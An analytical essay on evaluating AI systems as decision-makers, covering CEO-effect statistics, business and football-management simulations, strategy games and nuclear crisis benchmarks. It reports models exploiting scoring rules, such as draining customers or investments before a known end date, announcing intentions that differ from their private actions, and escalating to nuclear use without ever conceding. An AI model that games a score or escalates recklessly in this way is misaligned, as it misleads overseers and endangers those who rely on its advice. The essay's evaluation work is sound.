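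CEOs' average results can differ by chance alone because most CEOs serve for only a few years, and averages of a few random numbers differ from one another. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 firms and 3,627 CEOs. Splitting the firms' records by CEO adds 2,228 separate averages to the analysis. Each accounts for, on average, one part in 20,348 of purely random variation, so together they should account for about 11 per cent, and Quigley and Graffin measured 11.0 per cent.

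They argued, however, that Fitza had drawn the wrong conclusion. A standard correction for the number of averages reduced the CEO effect to zero in the random data but left 13.0 per cent in the real data. A multilevel model, which accounts for yearly results being grouped by CEO, CEOs by firm and firms by industry, gave a CEO effect of 0.1 per cent in the random data and 21.8 per cent in the real data.

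This answers Fitza's statistical point, but Quigley and Graffin conceded that it doesn't rule out luck that lasts for a CEO's whole tenure. A new CEO may inherit a predecessor's successful product, or a lawsuit over a predecessor's mistake. Quigley and Graffin expected such luck to cancel out over many CEOs, because it makes them look worse than they are as often as it makes them look better.

Luck can inflate the measured CEO effect even if it averages out to zero, because the method measures the spread between CEOs. Suppose half of CEOs truly add 3 points to profits and half subtract 3, and that luck independently adds or subtracts another 3. The results are 6, 0, 0 and −6 in equal numbers. The average is still zero, but the variance has doubled from 9 to 18, and the method would count all of it as the CEOs' effect. Fitza (2017) argued in his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, that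 under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use.

Real results also have trends, which purely random numbers lack. To account for this, Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, kept the real results and shuffled the order in which leaders served, leaving each leader's term in one piece. When they shuffled the mayors of large American cities, most mayors were matched with years in which someone else had governed. The mayors still appeared to explain 61 per cent of the variation in employment, at least as much as they did in their real order.

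For national leaders, the real order explained growth better than nearly all the shuffled orders, and the effect was again about 1.5 percentage points of growth. Berry and Fowler found little evidence of an effect for CEOs. Their simulations suggest that the method usually detects leader effects that account for 15 per cent of the variation but often misses those that account for 5 per cent, so CEOs could still have a small effect.

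Later work has not settled the matter. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) generally confirmed an earlier finding of a large CEO effect. *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* (Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt, 2023) rejected both the recent findings of a much larger effect and the claim that the effect is nearly all chance.

*Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing the CEO helps a statistical model predict results outside the data it was fitted to. Across 1,245 firms and 1,779 CEOs over 20 years, knowing the CEO made no substantial difference. A ministry choosing a negotiator similarly needs to know whether a good record predicts good results in the next negotiation.

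### Grading the decision by what was known

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know that luck played a part. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in their 1988 paper *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. They described medical decisions and gambles to students, along with the results. In one case, a surgeon had to decide whether to perform a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, although they had all the information the decision-maker had. Most of the students who were asked said that results should not affect their ratings.

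Results are sometimes evidence of how good a decision was. If a surgeon's patients keep surviving, the surgeon may know something that the grader doesn't. Baron and Hershey ruled out this possibility by telling the students everything relevant. An evaluator of real negotiations rarely knows everything that the negotiator knew, so it would be a mistake to ignore results altogether.

The alternative is to grade the decision on what was known when the negotiator made it. The ministry would give experts only the documents available at the time, with any mention of later events removed, and ask them to grade the reasoning. Suppose an AI negotiates a treaty with a sensible rule for dry years, and the worst drought in a century then destroys the treaty. Graders who don't know about the drought can give the AI credit for the rule. They can also mark down a treaty with no such rule, even if ten wet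 years have made it look like a success. The ministry gets its answer in weeks, and every decision provides evidence, however it turned out.

The drawback is that expert opinion replaces actual results as the standard. If all the experts underestimate the risk of drought, they will give high marks to an AI that underestimates it too, and may mark down one that gets it right. Only results can reveal such a shared mistake. It's also hard to reconstruct what a negotiator knew, since much of it may have come from conversations that nobody wrote down.

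### Ways to shorten the wait

Evaluators can get more evidence from results by choosing decisions that are small, similar and frequent. The river ministry might have the AI recommend weekly water releases at forty minor dams. This would produce over 2,000 results a year, though results from neighbouring dams and consecutive weeks would not be independent. A government pilot could do the same with routine casework.

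Forecasting tournaments are another source of quick results. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on questions that resolved after an average of 38 days. But a small tournament can still rank forecasters wrongly. Lu cites a calculation that a forecaster with noisy judgement would beat a perfect one 24 per cent of the time in a tournament of 50 questions. The larger difficulty is that someone can be good at many small decisions and still be bad at the rare large one.

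Evaluators can also use intermediate results. The ministry doesn't have to wait ten years to see whether both parliaments ratify the treaty, whether the upstream country releases the promised water in the first dry season, or whether the two sides use the treaty's procedure to settle their first disagreement. The size of a shortfall also provides more information than whether one occurred. But these results help only if they predict whether the treaty will last, and ratification may not, because a vague treaty may be easy to ratify when it leaves the hardest questions unanswered.

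Where paired comparisons are possible, they save the most time. Evaluators give the same cases to the AI and to a person, so neither can score better by getting easier ones. Suppose both succeed in 45 per cent of cases, only the AI succeeds in 15 per cent, only the person succeeds in 5 per cent, and both fail in the rest. The success rates are still 60 and 50 per cent. The difference within a pair has a variance of 0.19, compared with 0.49 for two separate groups, so by the same formula evaluators need about 150 cases instead of 385 in each group.

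Pairing can also make better use of results that evaluators already have. On the 334 questions in Lu's main set, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had an average squared error of 0.135, while the smaller o4-mini had 0.159. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, too small to establish which model is better. Since both models answered the same questions, comparing their errors question by question could give a clearer answer.

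Evaluators can't get such a pair from a real river, because the two governments will sign only one treaty. They can instead ask each negotiator for a draft and have experts compare the drafts, or they can use a simulation or a game, which they can restart from the same position for each player.

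## Strategy games and business simulations

Simulations make the sample-size problem much smaller. Evaluators can run the same invented company or war a hundred times and have a score within hours. People can play the same cases, which provides a human baseline. But a designer writes the rules and decides what earns points, so a high score shows skill in the designer's version of business or diplomacy. That version may leave out regulators or make customers more forgiving than real ones. More runs don't correct this, because every run uses the same rules. In war games, designers often set no winning score, so evaluators compare a model's choices with people's.

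### Back Bay Battery

Business schools have used simulations for years to teach strategy. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on one of the best known, Back Bay Battery. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue, and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player reads reports on sales, customers and the market, then enters 14 numbers, seven for each technology: a sales forecast, a price and research budgets for five features.

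Around year four, cheap foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery, and good management can only limit the losses. Supercapacitor sales can grow very fast, but only if the player has already spent several years improving the features that customers find lacking. A player who ignores the supercapacitor can make high profits while the company shrinks, while one who rushes into it runs out of cash. The best results usually come from defending the old business and investing early and modestly in the new one.

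In the standard classroom version, the company can also dismiss the player, which ends the run. This happens if sales fall 50 per cent short of the forecast in any year, if they stay more than 20 per cent short for over three years, or if the company loses money three years in a row.

Allen and McDonald tested 21 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and 13 open-source models. A program gave each model the year's information and entered its answers into the simulation. They prompted the models only to make strategic decisions based on that information. Neither the models nor the students who play the exercise are told whether profit, revenue or growth matters most.

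Allen and McDonald compared the models with 249 MBA students at one American university, using each student's first full run. The runs came from five years between 2018 and 2025. The students worked alone for an hour or two, outside class. They had an advantage over the models because their course dealt with this same tension between old and new technologies. The later students were told not to use AI, but some may have used it anyway. Allen and McDonald checked that the results held for each year's students. They treat the student average as a point of reference because the students and the models played under different conditions.

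### Masking the exercise

Advice on how to win Back Bay Battery is publicly available, so it may be in the text used to train language models. *Contamination* is the presence of test material or its solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model could do well by remembering the advice.

Allen and McDonald therefore masked the exercise. Their program replaced identifying names before any text reached a model, so Back Bay Battery became EnergyCo, the supercapacitor became the Quantum Storage Cell, and energy density became the Specific Energy Index. They also reworded the opening briefing. They deliberately let the models use general ideas about old and new technologies, because applying such ideas is part of the skill.

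To check the masking, six models were asked to explain the Back Bay Battery simulation and how to win it. Four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. When asked about the EnergyCo simulation instead, none gave useful advice. Four made up a simulation and two said they didn't know it.

The first half of this check is good evidence that contamination was a real danger. The second half is weaker, because a question that contains only an invented name gives a model nothing to recognise. During a run, however, the model reads about a company with two technologies, three groups of customers and a foreign price war, and might recognise the exercise from those details. A stricter check would give a model the whole masked briefing and ask which exercise it came from.

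Allen and McDonald argue that any leak would probably change the models' scores but not how the models compare. This may not hold, since some models may have memorized more of their training data than others. But the results make the concern less pressing, because several of the most advanced models did badly by neglecting the investment that the exercise is meant to teach.

### One score from three measures

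The benchmark combines total profit over the eight years, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year. To avoid counting the same sales twice, Allen and McDonald leave the last item out of total revenue. They rescale each measure so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1,

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

and average the three with equal weights.

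On this score, early models such as GPT-3.5 did far worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four date from around early 2025 and beat the student average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below it, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which Allen and McDonald added in December 2025.

Models in the weaker group earned high profits but little revenue from the new technology. In a typical explanation, GPT-5 proposed stopping supercapacitor research because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". These models also tended to lose the job earlier, which reduced their total revenue.

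Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline over time, but the dates don't separate the two groups cleanly. In the version names they list, o3 and o4-mini have the same date in April 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4, which did well, is a month newer than o3, which did badly. Allen and McDonald also call the better performers "lighter" models, so size may explain the difference as much as age does.

In a version of the exercise without dismissals, GPT-5 and o3 again earned high profits but little from the new technology. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, came first, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline, and o3-mini did noticeably worse than before. Allen and McDonald explain that o3-mini had often done well in the main test because its cautious prices reduced the risk of dismissal, even though it invested little in the supercapacitor. This is a problem of construct validity, because the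 test was meant to measure long-term investment and its winner owed much of its score to avoiding dismissal.

Allen and McDonald also tried another prompt that told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still scored lower than the lighter models had with the original prompt. Models such as o3-mini did much worse because they spent so much on the new technology that the company lost money and dismissed them. The average score fell, and newer models now did better than older ones.

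Newer models fell behind when the prompt left the goal open and did relatively well when it named one. Allen and McDonald suggest that the newer models follow instructions more literally, which can hurt their performance when the goal is unclear. But neither prompt included the scoring criteria. A third prompt listing the three measures and their weights would help show whether the newer models were unable to balance the two businesses or had guessed that the owner wanted profit.

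Profit would have been a good guess under different weights. Here are scores for two imaginary models, on the same scales from 0 to 1.

| Invented scores | Profit | Revenue | New technology | Equal weights | Weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Model G | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Model G wins with equal weights, but model P wins once profit counts for more than about 47 per cent, if the other two measures share the remaining weight equally. An owner who lives on the dividends might well prefer model P, while one who plans to sell the company after year eight would care more about its prospects.

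Equal weights are not neutral either, because two of the three measures largely reward growth. In the models' runs, new-technology revenue had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue but only 0.20 with profit. Allen and McDonald warn that the combined score depends on the weights and advise reading it alongside the separate measures.

### Two benchmarks called CEO-Bench

Two unrelated papers from 2026 use the name CEO-Bench. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton, puts a model in charge of an invented software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with a million dollars and no customers. The model writes and runs code to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large customers and search the company's records. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer this from cancellations, complaints and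 sales. Competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

Equations determine almost everything that happens, including whether each customer subscribes. The Princeton team wanted to avoid a weakness in an earlier vending machine benchmark, where a language model played the supplier and could reward unrealistic promises. The score is the cash left on the last day, and a company that runs out of cash is bankrupt. Sixteen models played three times each. These are some of the results.

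| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | $15.8 million | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Even in their best runs, 13 of the 16 models finished with less money than they would have had by leaving the million dollars in the bank.

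Ranking models by their best run also favors reckless ones, even though a real company gets only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190, so its average final cash was only about $3.8 million.

The program that beat every model kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers, and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. The comparison favored the program because the researchers found its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, whereas each model had to learn about the market while running the company. The result shows that it was possible to make more money than the models did, but not that fixed rules would beat a language model in a market that neither had seen before.

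Only cash on day 500 counts towards the score, so a company with no customers left can outscore a healthy one. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol built up large numbers of customers and then let them fall to zero, while Claude Fable 5 kept some until the final week. Back Bay Battery would have penalised this behaviour because it counts new-technology revenue in the final year.

The results also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory. The Princeton team mostly used a simple harness of its own. When it switched Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, which are both designed mainly for programming, the models took fewer steps per simulated day and did worse. A model that does well in one harness may therefore do worse in another.

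*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEO-Bench, a test of a narrower skill. The model must move money between a company's divisions after reading conflicting advice from four executives. The finance chief might warn about debt while the marketing chief says an opportunity is about to disappear. A rule-based program grades whether the plan weighs the conflicting advice, moves a suitable amount of money, accounts for earlier decisions and stays within the constraints.

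Dai and colleagues tested five models, most of them small or old, once on each of 13 scenarios, with no human baseline. The models produced valid plans in 60 of the 65 attempts. Their most common fault was too much caution, and the program marked 21 plans as not bold enough.

The designers use their own judgement about how bold a plan should be, and in one case their scoring conflicts with their commentary. A division that had been growing quickly lost 35 per cent of its potential market. The model GPT-OSS-20B proposed withdrawing money from it in two stages, in line with the operations chief's advice. Dai and colleagues call this the most nuanced response, but it scored 79, compared with 88 for Qwen-Plus's larger, immediate cut.

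### Twenty seasons of football management

Designers can write a score that discourages players from stripping a company of its assets before the game ends. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for an invented football club, which a model manages for 20 seasons in a league of 16. The model buys and sells footballers, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and young footballers, chooses the team, and answers to a board that can dismiss it. Nobody can see a footballer's true ability, and each scout has a permanent bias. A run has roughly 340 to 400 decision points. At each one, the model starts a new conversation with a summary of the club's position, access to past records, and a notebook of its own plans.

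For a club that has gained value, the score is

S = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

where H is the number of honours points, V is the rise in the club's net worth after inflation, and M is the value of the squad. A league title earns 100 honours points, and a place in the top four earns 20. The last two terms use averages over the final three seasons, so a manager gains less by selling everyone at the end. Cash above three times the annual wage bill counts at only 30 per cent of its value.

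The logarithms reward all-round performance. Counting titles alone, the first adds about 17.7 to the score, the second 8.7 and the tenth only 1.8. A designer who cared most about winning titles could have left the logarithm out of the first term, which might have changed the ranking. Wang and colleagues chose the weights by testing simple scripted managers and fixed them before scoring any model, so they couldn't adjust the weights to favour a particular model.

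All 15 models completed all 20 seasons in each of three generated leagues. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score at 90.9, compared with 95.5 for a scripted manager that could see the hidden information. Six people who had never played before also took part. Four of them failed to keep their clubs going, and the best finished at the bottom of the models' table. This reverses the usual order, but six beginners are a weak baseline, and people with practice might do much better.

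In a second test, the 15 models and one scripted manager competed in the same league. Fable 5 came first again, but ten models won at least one title, and the middle of the ranking changed. A model's results against scripted rivals therefore don't reliably predict how it will do against rivals that adapt.

High-scoring models kept little cash idle, renewed contracts early and, above all, cut investments that were slow to pay off as the end approached. Cutting them makes sense when the game is known to stop after season 20, but a real club has no such end date, so even this more careful score partly rewards skill at finishing a game. All the models kept bidding too low for players, even though asking prices rose after each rejected bid, and they needed a median of 30 offers for every completed signing.

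### Estimating progress in Civilization V

FM-Bench awards honours every season, but many strategy games produce one winner after hundreds of turns. *Civilization V* is a computer game in which players build rival empires and can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. In a game with eight equal players, each has a 12.5 per cent chance of winning. Evaluators counting only wins would need about 376 games in each group, by the same formula as for treaties, to distinguish that rate from an AI's win rate of 20 per cent.

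Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, get more information from each game by estimating every player's chance of winning at every turn.

1. They record 23 features of each player's position, covering areas such as technology, the economy and military strength, and express them relative to the other players.
2. They train a statistical model on finished games to predict the winner from these features.
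3. They average each player's estimated chances over a game, giving later turns more weight, and compare the result with that of the strongest player. They then adjust for the civilisation that each player received, since some are better than others.
4. They convert the standings from many games into ratings like those of chess players. A higher rating means a better chance of finishing ahead of an opponent.

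Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested the predictions on games they had held back from training. When comparing one position from an eventual winner with one from a loser, the statistical model gave the winner's position the higher chance of victory 86.5 per cent of the time. The game's own running score favoured the winner's position 82.5 per cent of the time and was poor at predicting any victory other than conquest. Seven estimation methods produced similar ratings.

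The estimates are imperfect, though. In about a quarter of the games, the calculation had to move the actual winner up to first place because another player had looked stronger overall. Leaving out this correction barely changed the order of the ratings. A more serious risk is that the statistical model learns what winning usually looks like, so it would underrate an AI that won by an original route that looked weak until the last few turns.

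The researchers used the method to rate seven language models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, over 307 games. The models set goals and priorities, while the game's built-in AI moved the armies and ran the cities. Some copies read a detailed report each turn, while others read briefings by a second language model in place of the details about cities, armies and recent events. None of these players was reliably stronger overall than the built-in AI playing alone, which was rated 1500. The best, Kimi-K2.5 with briefings, reached 1503. The language models' choices did help, since a control player that chose technologies and policies at random, and kept its other priorities at their default values, reached 1339.

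The briefings raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99. Sonnet's exact figure is uncertain because it played only 28 games in each form, while some other models' ratings took 50 or 60 games to settle. Still, this is another case where the same model did well or badly depending on the system around it.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues suggest that other benchmarks could use their method wherever progress is visible and the final result is clear. Evaluators would also need many finished games to learn how progress relates to the final result. Water treaties lack both a clear final result and a large set of finished cases.

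### Diplomacy, from Cicero to general models

The board game Diplomacy is closer to real negotiation. Its seven players talk in private and promise to support each other, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. In 2022 Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to play Diplomacy with these private talks at a high level against people. It combined a language model, trained on messages from earlier games, with a separate program that planned its moves. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

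Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another two dozen games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but it relied mainly on its strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

Cicero is now mostly of historical interest because its makers built it only for Diplomacy. In 2025, Duffy, Paech and colleagues published *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a harness that describes the board in text so general language models can play without extra training. Even a model with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, could complete games reliably, although larger models played better. The harness also lets researchers return to an important moment in a game and study it repeatedly, which is impossible with a real negotiation.

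Newer tests with many competing models rely less on conversation. In CivBench, a model expresses its attitude to each rival as a number from −100 to 100. In FM-Bench's shared league, clubs that want the same player submit sealed bids. These tests provide better evidence about planning than about persuasion. Evaluators can test persuasion more directly by having models bargain with real people.

### Whether the scores transfer

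A simulation is useful as a proxy only if its scores predict performance elsewhere. Allen and McDonald tested this in a limited way by comparing models' scores on Back Bay Battery with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. From GPT-3.5 to o4-mini, models that did better on the science questions were generally better at running the battery company. Among the most recent models, the relationship reversed. They conclude that progress in science, coding and chat no longer reliably predicts progress in strategy, and suggest that training for those areas may have made models worse at handling uncertainty.

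The evidence for that explanation is weak. The reversal appeared in a few models playing one exercise with one prompt, and newer models did better than older ones with the other prompt. It also doesn't seem to extend to other simulations, since Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable general models of 2026, led both FM-Bench and the Princeton CEO-Bench. It is much safer to conclude only that a high score in science doesn't by itself establish skill in strategy.

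Scores may also fail to transfer because a benchmark uses the same game every time. Developers can tune their models to that game, and nobody knows whether a good result depends on some peculiarity of it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) addresses this with a program that invents two-player, zero-sum card games with hidden information. Evaluators can generate new games whenever they need them, which makes contamination much less likely than with a published game.

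Shadarevian and colleagues selected 50 games from a pool of 2,000 and had nine models play more than 36,000 matches. Newer and more advanced models did better on average. GPT-5, a Claude model and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the top three and were close in overall strength, although GPT-5 had fallen below the student average in Back Bay Battery. But the advantages of GPT-5 and Claude changed more unpredictably between similar games than Gemini's did, an inconsistency that Shadarevian and colleagues call *jaggedness*. For a buyer, a jagged model's good average is a less reliable guide to how it will handle a new case, even one that resembles the test.

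As with repeated runs of one river dispute, extra matches of the same card game add little evidence about how a model handles an unfamiliar game. GENSTRAT in effect provides 50 cases, while Back Bay Battery provides only one, even though the models played it hundreds of times.

New card games still resemble each other more than they resemble a budget or a treaty, where both sides can gain and the parties may argue about the rules. Evaluators could first check whether success in a game or simulation predicts success at real work in people, for example by tracking whether MBA students who ran the simulated battery company well later ran real businesses better.

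## Crisis simulations without an agreed answer

A crisis simulation is harder to score than a simulated battery company, whose money evaluators can count after eight years. When warships from two countries nearly collide in a simulated strait, nobody knows which response is right, and designers often make sure that no option is clearly best. Evaluators can still measure how far a model escalates the conflict, how often its choices match people's, and whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

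All of these measures describe patterns in a model's choices, not its skill. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba was itself an escalation, so a test that penalised every escalation would have ranked it below doing nothing. A model that recommended an air strike instead would have matched some of Kennedy's advisers. Consistency doesn't show skill either, because a model can give the same bad answer every time.

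### How far models escalate

The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest because its models date from 2023. In each run, copies of one language model controlled eight fictional nations, named after colours, for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

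All five models tested showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even when the game started peacefully. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But no humans played the same game, so we can't tell whether eight human players with the same list of actions would have kept the peace.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI on the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, a test made of single questions. It has 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario offers two or three options, and swapping in different countries brings the total to 66,473 observations. On escalation questions with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time, and a Llama 3.1 model about 45 per cent.

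Both percentages depend on which crises the designers wrote, so neither is good or bad by itself. If most of the scenarios described an invasion already under way, a model that chose force 45 per cent of the time might be cautious. The gap between the models is more informative, because it means an official's choice of model could change the advice they receive.

Longer games let models bluff and react to each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model went through three steps:

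1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, described only in words, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a harsher one to represent an accident, and only the player who had chosen the original action knew about the replacement.

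Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its one game against itself. These are the shares of those appearances in which the model reached each level of the ladder.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

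The last column includes accidental all-out wars as well as deliberate ones. Both of GPT-5.2's came from the accident rule, which escalated choices that were already extreme. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. The first column may overstate actual nuclear use. The ladder places threatening a strategic strike above carrying out battlefield nuclear strikes, so a player who went straight to the threat would count as having passed the lower level. Payne, however, wrote that "nuclear use was near-universal" in a blog post that Axios quoted in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

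No model chose one of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. The rules may also be partly responsible, because every game had a winner and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, so a player who made a concession moved closer to defeat. Real governments sometimes gain from conceding a point in ways that a game's score would not record.

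Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

The same model, GPT-5.2, appeared much less aggressive in a newer test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), also from CSIS and Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend one of five options in each of 76 written crises. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

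Part of this difference arises because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and each turn gave the players another chance to launch. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of launching on each turn would launch at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still well below 64 per cent, so the set-up probably matters too. Payne's models were trying to win a game against an opponent who struck back, while Jensen's answered a single question. An escalation rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

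### Agreement with people

One way to interpret such rates is to have people face the same crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. After learning that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they planned what to do next.

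GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all old models now, simulated whole teams, with 80 games for each configuration. Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The study had only 48 human teams, which makes differences harder to detect than in a larger sample.

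GPT-3.5 matched the experts most closely by this count. It was also more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. The count treats every action as equally important, so a model can score well by matching people on 16 minor decisions even if it differs on the one that starts a war.

Similar choices also don't imply similar reasoning. When Lamparth and colleagues described the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices didn't change significantly. The simulated discussions also had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", whereas real teams argue.

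*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, compared models with students instead of experts. Groups of students had played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. Six models then faced the same choices. In the first round, their choices matched the students' between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, the range fell to 16–33 per cent.

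Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' choices between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, which is roughly the agreement seen in the second round. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops, but the published prompt points to a simpler explanation. The students discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas each model had to decide for every actor in both rounds in a single reply. The models were therefore apparently responding to a first round they had made up themselves.

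Even with a better design, evaluators would need to know how often people agree with each other. Suppose 60 per cent of expert teams would impose sanctions and 40 per cent wouldn't. Two teams picked at random would agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always imposed sanctions would agree with 60 per cent of teams. The model would score higher than the average expert team just by always giving the most common answer. Without knowing how often groups of students agree with each other, evaluators can't tell whether Gemini's 54 per cent is poor or excellent.

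Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline partly because experts can disagree so starkly that a fair baseline would need answers from a wide range of them. Even then, the experts could all be wrong.

The experts in Lamparth's game also had no real ships or careers at risk, and it isn't clear how much this matters. Both Lamparth and Rivera cite earlier research by Emery in which heavily computerised war games led to more nuclear use, perhaps because people feel some of the moral weight of a decision even in a game. But that research compared people with machines, and judging the effect of real stakes would require comparing people in a game with people in a real crisis.

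Expert agreement is still useful for finding choices to investigate. If nearly every expert team rejects an action that a model often takes, evaluators should find out why, even if the model turns out to be right.

### Repeating, rewording and renaming

An apparent tendency can also come from an accident of the test, such as the order of the options or a single unlucky run. Jensen and colleagues checked for this more thoroughly than the earlier studies. They wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reshuffled each time, for about 380,000 answers across all models.

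On escalation prompts, models gave the same answer in all five runs only 43 per cent of the time. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials asking a model the same question could easily get different advice.

Agreement across five runs is a strict test. A model that gave its favourite answer 84 per cent of the time on every prompt would pass only about 42 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran the models at a setting that keeps some randomness in their answers. A lower setting would probably raise agreement, but it wouldn't make the advice better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

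Running the same prompt several times can show whether a model's high average reflects a consistent preference. DeepSeek was one of the two models most inclined towards nuclear options, but for 78 per cent of its nuclear answers, it chose a non-nuclear option in another run of the same prompt. Its high rate reflects inconsistency more than a settled preference for nuclear threats.

The list of options can distort results too. On arms control, the models had to either cooperate with an agreement or refuse, and GLM refused 72 per cent of the time. In a smaller check, Jensen and colleagues added the option "None of the above". The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Some of the refusals in the main test may therefore have been given because conditional cooperation was not an option.

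Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect. In otherwise identical crises, they chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference doesn't prove bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In one check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which a good adviser would take into account.

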